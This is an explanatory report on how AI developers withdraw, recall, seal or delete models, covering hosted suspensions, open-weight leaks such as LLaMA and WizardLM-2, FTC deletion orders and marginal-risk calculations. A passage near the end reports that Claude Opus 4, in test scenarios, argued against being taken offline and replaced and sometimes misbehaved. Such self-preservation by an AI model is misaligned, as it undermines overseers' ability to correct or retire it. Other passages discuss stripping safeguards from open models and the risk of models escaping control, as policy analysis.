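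Replacing a model causes different problems in other industries. A bank's fraud software may be built to read a single number from the model. If the new model adds a sentence of explanation, the software may fail to read the answer and hold up legitimate payments. A security team may find during an attack that the new model refuses to examine a malicious program.

Microsoft automatically moves many standard customers to a replacement model. This avoids an outage, but some of them will run a model they haven't tested. These customers can turn automatic upgrades off, but then their product stops working when the old model retires. For a tool that drafts marketing emails, an untested replacement is probably better than none. A hospital might prefer that its tool for making medication lists stop working, because staff would notice and could go back to making the lists themselves.

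### Preparing for a sudden withdrawal

Developers and customers can settle many of these questions before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues propose a contract clause that gives the developer an explicit right to restrict or withdraw a model for safety reasons and requires backup plans for critical uses. A useful clause would also set a deadline for cloud partners and specify who pays.

Some companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's deprecation policy includes an exception for safety, Amazon applies that exception to GPT-6.1 Sol, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire models in an emergency with shortened notice. These provisions protect the companies' right to act, but customers can't learn from them how much warning they would get in an emergency or which model would take over.

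Customers need a fallback model that they have already tested on their own work. Anthropic already uses Opus 4.8 to answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so many Fable 5 customers have seen how it handles some of their requests. But a company that lost Fable 5 entirely would also need Opus 4.8 to handle the requests that the classifiers don't flag.

A fallback from the same developer is usually easier to set up, but the same fault or government order could affect both models. A model from another company avoids that problem but costs more to maintain, because staff have to keep two sets of instructions and test both. Ordinary software or human staff may be the best backup for tasks that the business can do more slowly for a few days. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues say it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start than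 to rely on a backup.

Developers can also exempt a short list of safety-critical customers from a withdrawal and move everyone else to an older model, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. They have to draw up that list in advance, because they won't have time during a withdrawal to investigate thousands of customers' claims that they are essential.

OpenAI made a milder exemption when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It let business and education customers keep using the model in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until April 3, seven weeks longer than other users. That was reasonable for a routine retirement. In a safety withdrawal, exempting every business customer would leave far too many accounts with access to the model, and attackers would try to break into them. A developer could instead exempt only the systems that people's safety depends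 on, watch them closely and end the exemption as soon as a fallback is ready.

A plan may also have flaws that nobody notices until they try it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff to respond to the most likely and most serious emergencies. A customer can run a drill by blocking its main model in its own software for an hour at a quiet time, to see whether requests move to the fallback, whether the fallback can handle the traffic and whether staff know what to do. OpenAI's API lets software look up a model's planned shutdown date, which helps with routine retirements but won't warn anyone about an emergency.

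A developer's withdrawal drill has to include its cloud partners. The developer could withdraw a little-used test model from every platform and measure how long each one takes to stop serving it. There is little public evidence that developers do this. Anthropic promised in its 2025 safety policy to practice its emergency procedures, but it has since replaced that policy. The Fable 5 suspension served as an unplanned drill. The model returned unevenly across partner platforms, which suggests that a planned drill should also test how to restore a model.

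## Why open-weight models cannot be recalled

The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has copies, how many there are or how people have altered them. When a model runs on a disconnected machine in a customer's building, the developer at least knows which customer to contact. To recall an open-weight model, the developer would have to find every copy and get each owner to delete it. It can still make the model harder to find, riskier for law-abiding companies to use and less attractive than something newer.

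### What a developer can still do

| Step | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the download page | New downloads from the official source | Every existing copy, including copies on other sites |
| Sending copyright notices | Public copies on websites that comply | File-sharing networks, private copies, versions under other names |
| Ending the license | Use by companies that fear a lawsuit | Use by people who ignore licenses or hold one that can't be revoked |
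| Asking hosting companies to stop serving the model | Use by customers who rent access to it | Use on machines that people own or rent themselves |
| Releasing a safer successor | Use by people who want the newest model | Use by people who want the old one because it is dangerous |

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They can delete the files there in minutes, but downloading them is also quick. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte, and Forkast gives 1.4 terabytes for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At one gigabit per second, 1.4 terabytes takes just over three hours to download. The files fit on a single hard drive, and anyone who has the drive can copy them for someone else without using the internet.

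Copyright notices work best when the developer never gave the public permission to share the model. Open-weight licenses often do give that permission, so a person who re-uploads the weights may have done nothing wrong. The widely used Apache 2.0 license grants it irrevocably. Other licenses let the developer terminate them, but although a bank would probably comply, a criminal gang would not.

Asking hosting companies to stop serving the model is probably the most useful of these steps. Many users of a large open model rent access to it, and they would lose that access at once if the biggest hosts dropped the model. But the hosts can refuse, and a determined user can rent a server and load the model onto it.

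Altered copies are the hardest to trace. A website can recognize an exact copy by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its weights and therefore the fingerprint. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less space and runs on cheaper machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), so its 1.4 terabytes are about half a byte per weight. At two bytes per weight, a common format, it would take up 5.6 terabytes. Anyone can compress an open model further, usually with some loss of quality, and post the result under a new name.

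### The LLaMA leak

In 2023, Meta lost control of LLaMA, a family of four language models that it had not meant to publish. The models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. On February 24, Meta offered them to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial license. A week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package on BitTorrent, a system in which people send pieces of a file directly to one another.

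Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak. The company said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

Meta had a stronger legal position than most open-weight developers would, because its license had never let the public share the weights. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository that it said hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other users had copied the repository so many times that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. That made LLaMA harder to find, but GitHub could not remove the copies shared over BitTorrent, where no central website holds the file.

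In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive that models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" once released. They asked what Meta had done to track the copies and limit the damage. The only misuse of LLaMA itself that they cited was minor, people automating their Tinder conversations, and they were mostly worried about what might follow.

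The senators also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took offline because it gave false and troubling answers. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could still build another.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers in Asia published a model called WizardLM-2, and the company deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologized on social media and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive and otherwise harmful text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) cites an employee who said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication.

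404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the weights of WizardLM 2 in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew it, then put them back on the same two sites. The hosting company OctoAI was already offering the largest version as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and continued to do so. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* says that after the withdrawal, interest surged among people who presumed the model was toxic.

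OctoAI had an outside firm run the toxicity test that had been skipped before WizardLM-2's release. The model scored 98.33 for avoiding toxic answers (higher is better), compared with 89.46 for the model Microsoft had started from. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had reason to publish a good result, and only 50 of the 9,900 prompts were adversarial attacks. Still, the score suggests that the model Microsoft withdrew over the skipped test was fairly ordinary.

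One re-uploaded copy was still available on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than two years later. Its page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, listed an Apache 2.0 license and 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though that count may include automated downloads.

Microsoft withdrew its model before anyone could build much on it. A developer that discovered a danger six months after release would also have to deal with copies inside other companies' products.

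### Chinese models in American products

Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned about this kind of spread in November 2026. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they compared Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee had called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the warning that removing the models once they are established will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

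The chairmen gave a shorter estimate for individual cases. They wrote that replacing models derived from a Chinese original "can take months of work", and that tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told their investigators that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system but could switch models almost immediately in most other uses, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Several years therefore seems too long for a company that knows which models it uses, but more plausible for a whole economy in which many companies would first have to find out.

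It can be difficult to find out which models a product contains. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so an auditor would have found no invoices. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would help buyers identify the models inside a product. It would also help in a safety recall if suppliers filled it in honestly.

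The chairmen worry mainly about Chinese influence and American dependence. They want the U.S. government to support American open-weight models, which would be just as hard to recall.

But they also describe direct misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the chairmen, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that relied on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

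### What control would require once copies exist

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what governments would have to do about a catastrophically dangerous model after its weights got out. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers, so governments could in principle watch for forbidden training. But a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model.

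To stop people from running an open-weight model on small clusters of chips, governments would have to find and monitor those clusters too. They would then have to detect forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or verify that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and classes the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. He is a little more hopeful if only a limited group has the weights, because the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further. They would still struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy.

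Barnett recommends that governments keep some control possible by requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips.

He has in mind models that could cause mass deaths or help someone build a model that could. Few people would accept inspections of every small computing cluster to stop a model that writes convincing spam. For less extreme dangers, the realistic response to an open-weight model is to protect its likely targets, for instance by fixing the software flaws it can exploit.

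### Safety work before release

The safeguards that protect a hosted model do little once its weights are public. People who download the model can run it without the classifiers. The House chairmen estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Some open models refuse little even as released. When CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Forkast reports that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

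A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. An attacker who wants the missing ability then has to collect the material and train the model on it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, because it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained with that material and with other open models.

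| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, and put it behind DeepSeek's open model. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The unfiltered version had scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering reduced that lead by fewer than 10 points.

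The effect may have been small because Moonshot started late. Maier notes that K3.1 Pro shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so cuts at that stage would not have removed what the base had learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Filtering might work better for a subject such as making pathogens more contagious, where the dangerous material is more specialized and few users would miss it. Even then, a user could paste a missing paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine.

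Developers can also try to make a model resist fine-tuning. During training, they simulate an attacker who retrains the model on harmful examples, adjust the weights so that the retraining works less well, and repeat. Testers can then measure how much data and computing power it takes to restore a dangerous ability.

Suppose that stripping the safeguards from an ordinary open model costs $3,000, and that a defense multiplies that cost by 100. Few amateurs would pay $300,000, but a large criminal group might. Only one attacker has to pay, because that attacker can post the altered model for everyone else to download.

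A developer can find out before release how dangerous its model would be if these defenses failed. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), researchers trained the model on specialist material, taught it to use a web browser and a command line, and had it make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Overall, these deliberately harmful versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. On biology tests, they roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open models.

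This kind of test is especially informative because it measures capabilities close to those a skilled attacker could get from the model. But researchers can test only with the methods available at the time. Better agent software or cheaper computing may make the model more dangerous later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it. An open-weight model therefore needs a larger safety margin than a hosted one.

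In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, which it can still withdraw, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up in how people use it. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro in its own apps on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Z.ai had found the model highly capable of identifying and exploiting security flaws and wanted time to test and strengthen its controls.

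In two weeks, a developer can run more tests and improve a model's refusals, but attackers can strip the refusals out afterwards. Two weeks is also too short to learn much about how people will misuse the model. The House chairmen write that in September an American developer assessed Zhipu's newest open-weight model, probably GLM-5.3, and found that it could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

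*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, proposes that a developer choose the most open option the evidence supports and use what it learns from each release to decide on the next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Under either proposal, a developer would publish the weights when it had enough evidence, not on a date promised in advance.

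### The case for publishing weights

Some benefits of open weights exist because nobody can take the model back. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), published two days after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, points out that either the supplier of a hosted model or the supplier's government can cut off a company that uses it. A company that has downloaded the weights can keep using the model without anyone's permission. Zhipu used this argument to promote its own model, but it is a strong one for users such as a hospital in Brazil that relies on the model every day.

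The hospital has this independence only for the version it has already downloaded. The House chairmen note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The hospital could keep running its old copy but might never get a better one.

Open weights also allow closer scrutiny. Although LLaMA's release alarmed them, Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that full access to a model allows research and testing that are harder with closed systems, and that a larger community can find and fix vulnerabilities. They also warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition. A security team that can't get into a program like Project Glasswing can still run an open model on its own machines.

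*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* tries to weigh the benefits of open weights against the deaths they could cause. Its author guesses that around 100,000 more people a year would die, on average, if developers openly released models that could significantly help amateurs carry out deadly attacks. But the author worries most about far more powerful AI systems escaping human control and killing most or all people. Open weights could reduce that risk by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI, and the author thinks this effect could easily outweigh the others. Both estimates are guesses, and the claimed benefit is even harder to check than the death toll.

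Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that hackers need good agent software and enough computing power to run a very large model, as well as its weights. The essay concedes that the danger is more tangible than the more hypothetical risks that worried critics in the debate over GPT-4. The cost of computing holds some attackers back for now, but it keeps falling, and the weights will still be available when they can afford to run them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", even though open models trail the leading closed ones by several months.

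A developer could keep many of the benefits of open weights by publishing models well below any capability threshold and holding back those that come close, since independence and scrutiny don't always require the most powerful model. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today can become less risky as circumstances change, for example once defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. The developer could then publish the weights, and the public would only have had to wait some months for them.

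## Deleting a model's weights

Withdrawing a hosted model cuts off its users but leaves the weights on the developer's machines, where someone can still steal them and staff can still run the model. Deleting the weights ends both risks if the developer finds every copy. But complete deletion is irreversible, and outsiders can't yet confirm that no copies remain.

A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's classifiers, so theft of the weights is as dangerous after the model is withdrawn as it is while the model is in service. The risk from internal use is easier to overlook. Anthropic recognizes in its current safety policy that a company's internal tools may be less restricted than its public products. An engineer could keep using a withdrawn model to write code, or train the next model on its answers. Managers can forbid this, but they can also lift the ban later.

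### What the developer has to destroy

| Copy | Where it comes from | Why a search may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies | Machines that run the model for customers and staff | A large service has many, often in several data centers |
| Training checkpoints | Snapshots that staff save while training the model | They may sit in research storage, away from the product |
| Backups | Automatic systems that protect against lost files | They can keep a file long after someone deletes the original |
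| Partners' copies | Cloud companies and customers with their own installations | The developer has to rely on the partner's word |
| Fine-tuned versions | Customers and staff who trained the model further | They have other names and slightly different weights |
| Distilled models | Smaller models that learned to imitate the original's answers | They contain none of its weights but may have some of its abilities |

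A checkpoint saved late in training can be nearly as capable as the finished model. One saved before safety training may be the worst copy to overlook, because it has most of the model's abilities but hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

Encryption can shorten the search for copies. If a developer has always kept its copies encrypted, it can destroy the key and make all of them unreadable, including backups it has forgotten. However, a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone may have copied the decrypted weights then.

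Even a perfect deletion leaves the training data, the software and the people who know how to use them. The developer, or a competitor with similar knowledge, could build the model again, and this gets cheaper every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. If a model cost $100 million to train and computing prices stayed the same, an equally capable model would cost about $11 million two years later at the slowest of those rates and $28,000 at the fastest. That range is too wide for planning, but even at the slowest rate, deletion mostly just delays the return of an equally capable model.

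### Why outsiders can't verify a deletion

An inspector who watches a company wipe a disk can confirm that one copy of the weights is gone, but would need a reliable record of every place the weights had ever been to prove that no other copies exist. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", partly because ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across separate chips.

Tamper-proof records of the whole training run would help show that no copies of the weights remain, but they wouldn't prove it, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct weights from physical traces of a chip's activity, such as changes in its power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider because the chips are on its own premises. Barnett therefore recommends at least monitoring what a developer runs after it has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and watching for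 attempts to move the weights elsewhere. This would still miss any copy moved before the monitoring began.

Barnett mainly considers governments that need to convince rival governments, which will assume the worst. A court or regulator dealing with an ordinary company can accept weaker evidence. It could compare the company's storage records with its deletion records, look for large transfers in its network logs, question engineers separately, and protect employees who report a hidden copy.

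If a company's records list 212 copies of a model and it can document destroying them all, an inspector knows that the company has accounted for every recorded copy. Neither the inventory nor the destruction records would include a copy that an engineer saved to a drive without logging it. The evidence is still useful, because hiding a copy would require advance planning or false records, and several people might have to keep quiet.

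### US orders to destroy models

The nearest legal precedent comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Since 2019, it has ordered several companies to destroy models built with data that it believed they had obtained or used unlawfully. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), an overview by the law firm Mintz, cites Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter's argument that companies that collect data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

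The first deletion order, against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from Facebook users' data. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) lists later orders against Everalbum, Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo. The Kurbo order, which concerned children's personal information, required destroying the models as well as the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022).

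Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and also developed face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. To show compliance, Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a fuller report after a year. The FTC could also demand further reports and records, due within ten days, and interview any staff who agreed to talk, but the order did not require an outside inspection.

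Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, signed the one-year report in May 2022. The company covered the deletion in one sentence, confirming that it had sent the FTC the required statements on time. The report is public because the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, urged the FTC to publish it so that people wouldn't have to file a records request, as the group recounts in *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

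Paravision also reported that it was still selling face recognition trained on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers. This was consistent with the order, since the FTC had objected to how the company used people's photos. The order would have failed if the FTC had wanted to remove the company's ability to offer face recognition.

A sworn statement probably works reasonably well in a case like this, because a company that can lawfully train a replacement has little reason to risk a perjury charge by hiding the old model. A company would be much more tempted to hide a model that was worth billions of dollars or that an army wanted. The FTC's broad wording would also be hard to apply to a leading language model. If a dangerous model had written 2 percent of the training text for five later models, an order covering anything developed "in part" with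 it would require the company to destroy all five.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a case about safety. The FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, leading to store bans and police reports. According to Mintz, the proposed order required Rite Aid to destroy the photos and videos, along with any models derived from them. The FTC therefore used deletion partly in response to what the system had done to people, although the order still identified the models by the data used to build them.

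The FTC has since become less keen on such orders. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the agency is reviewing past orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation" and that it set one aside in December 2025.

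The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid required no deletion. OkCupid had given photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted 3 million photos. It then told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so outsiders can't tell what a complete deletion would have included.

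### Reasons to keep the weights

Deleting a model soon after an incident would destroy much of the evidence. Saved conversations show what the model did, but investigators need the weights to test what it would have done with a slightly different prompt, or whether a proposed repair would have worked. They may also want to compare the model with its successor to see whether both have the same fault.

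Courts may need the model too. If a family sues over a death, its experts may want to test the version that their relative used. The FTC's Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, for instance as evidence in a pending case, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the duty to preserve the material ended, the company had 30 days to confirm the deletion. A safety order could copy this arrangement, with stricter rules on storage.

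The developer may also want to bring back a withdrawn model once it is safe enough. Without the weights, the developer would have to pay to train a new model and test it from the beginning.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* adds reasons that concern the models themselves. In test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when none were available, it sometimes misbehaved in ways that worried the company. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices will make such behavior less likely. The scenarios were fictional and concerned replacement more than deletion, so the results are weak evidence that keeping old weights makes today's models safer.

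The reason Anthropic calls "most speculative" is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. If they do, deleting a model might seriously harm it, and the company could never make up for that. Keeping the file costs little and leaves time to learn more. But the model's possible interests would have to be weighed against the risk that a stolen copy could hurt people.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

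In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and those it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, but it did not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the plan as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

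When Anthropic made this promise, its old commitment to delete weights it couldn't secure was still in force. The promise made no exception for dangerous models, so for almost four months the company was committed to keeping every released model and also to deleting one in some circumstances. It was unlikely to have to choose between them, because it had already introduced the stronger security that the old commitment called for.

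The conflict ended in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the deletion clause, and it has not restored the clause. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry use very strong security for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons. It suggests roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organization RAND, but doesn't commit to reaching that level on its own. If Anthropic released such a model and then found that it couldn't protect the weights well enough, its only published promise about them would be to keep them.

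However, Anthropic needs to keep only one copy of each model to fulfill this promise. It could destroy the other checkpoints and backups, have its cloud partners do the same, and restrict access to the remaining copy.

### Deletion and sealed storage compared

Under its old policy, Anthropic would have tried an isolated network before deleting anything. Sealed storage would go further, because nobody would run the model. A developer could encrypt one copy, put it on a drive with no network connection, and divide the key among five people so that any three could unlock it. One or two of the five could work for an outside body, and every opening would be recorded.

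| | Deletion | Sealed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Impossible once every copy is gone | Unlikely, but possible |
| Later internal use | Requires retraining | Requires the key holders' agreement |
| Investigation and court evidence | Only saved records remain | Experts can still test the model |
| A mistaken decision | Permanent | Reversible |
| Proof for outsiders | They can't rule out hidden copies | They can inspect the sealed copy but can't rule out others |

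Sealed weights are much easier to protect than weights in use. A hosted model has to run on many machines that take requests from the internet, and some staff need regular access to those machines. Anthropic's 2025 security standard did not cover theft by employees with that kind of access. A sealed drive needs no regular users, so the developer can guard it against nearly everyone.

A sealed copy could still be stolen. If the chance of theft were 0.5 percent each year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent. That might be too high for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. But the danger from theft should shrink as training becomes more efficient. Even at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, after five years a thief could train an equally capable model with 1/243 of the original computing, and so would gain less by stealing the old one.

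Sealed storage is therefore usually the better choice for a hosted model, at least until investigators and courts have finished with it. Deletion makes more sense when a developer can't protect even one offline copy, or when nobody trusts its executives to leave the copy sealed. Deletion may also be safer if the company is failing. Anthropic's promise applies only while the company exists, and a bankruptcy court might treat a dangerous model's weights as property to sell.

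## Whether withdrawing one model lowers risk when similar ones remain

A developer can withdraw, seal or delete its own model, but not its competitors' models. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's app, a withdrawal seems to hurt customers a great deal and protect nobody. This argument depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to open-weight releases, saying that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to find elsewhere. The paper also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

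Withdrawing a model lowers risk somewhat unless everyone who misuses it switches to another model that helps them at least as much.

### Counting the misuse a withdrawal prevents

Suppose N people are using a model to attempt serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, and each succeeds with probability p. If the developer withdraws the model, a share s of them switch to the best substitute and each succeed with probability q. The rest carry on without AI and each succeed with probability b.

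Before the withdrawal, Np attempts succeed on average. Afterwards, Nsq of the switchers' attempts succeed, and N(1 − s)b of the others'. The number of successes avoided is therefore

N(p − sq − (1 − s)b).

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 misusers who each have a 2 percent chance of success with the model and a 0.5 percent chance without AI. The calculation assumes that 80 percent of them switch to a similar model. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real model.

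| Substitute's success rate (q) | Successes before | Successes after, switchers | Successes after, others | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (somewhat worse) | 20 | 12 | 1 | 7 avoided |
| 2% (equally good) | 20 | 16 | 1 | 3 avoided |
| 3% (weaker safeguards) | 20 | 24 | 1 | 5 more |

Even if the substitute is equally good, the withdrawal prevents three successes, because 200 people don't switch and their chance of success falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. With these numbers, the withdrawal does more harm than good only if the substitute's success rate is above about 2.4 percent.

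The 800 people in the last row could have used the better substitute all along, so the row applies only to misusers who didn't know about it or hadn't bothered to try it. Some of them would probably have found it anyway. But the formula also leaves out a drawback of driving misusers away. The developer of a hosted model can spot, ban and report them, but not once they are running an open-weight model on their own machines.

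Three fewer successes would justify cutting off millions of customers if the successes were epidemics, but hardly if they were spam campaigns. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine a closely related question in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. They ask when a competitor's less safe model means that a company can weaken its own safeguards without increasing total risk. For misuse, this would require attackers to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The first two conditions determine what share of attackers switch.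 Williams and colleagues consider both questionable and think the third is unlikely to hold.

The formula leaves out that third condition. If 1,000 attackers each had a 2 percent chance of success with either of two models alone but 3 percent with both, withdrawing one model would reduce expected successes from 30 to 20, even if every attacker kept using the other.

Substitutes matter less for harms that nobody intends. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, people who switch to a competitor's model remain in danger only if that model has a similar fault. The risk of a model escaping human control may add up across models. If each of two models independently had a 1 percent chance of escaping, withdrawing one would cut the total risk roughly in half, regardless of where its users went.

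### How good the substitutes are

The clearest test of whether other models could do what a suspended one did came after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. All eight models it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

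On these results, switching off Fable 5 did very little to stop anyone from repeating what Amazon had done. Users whose sessions moved to Opus 4.8 still had a model that could do it, and nobody could have recalled Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic did not publish how often each model succeeded, and a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts would be a poor substitute for one that finds it every time.

The tests also covered only what was in Amazon's report. If, as Fox Business reported, Amazon and other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, the substitutes would have had to match those abilities to pose the same risk.

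Few models could have done so in June. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. It found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, especially on attacks with many steps.

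A withdrawn Mythos model would have had good substitutes for finding flaws but much weaker ones for exploiting them. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations, and the total in May 2026 was 262 percent above its 2025 baseline. Much of that increase may have come from more searching rather than a leap in ability, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

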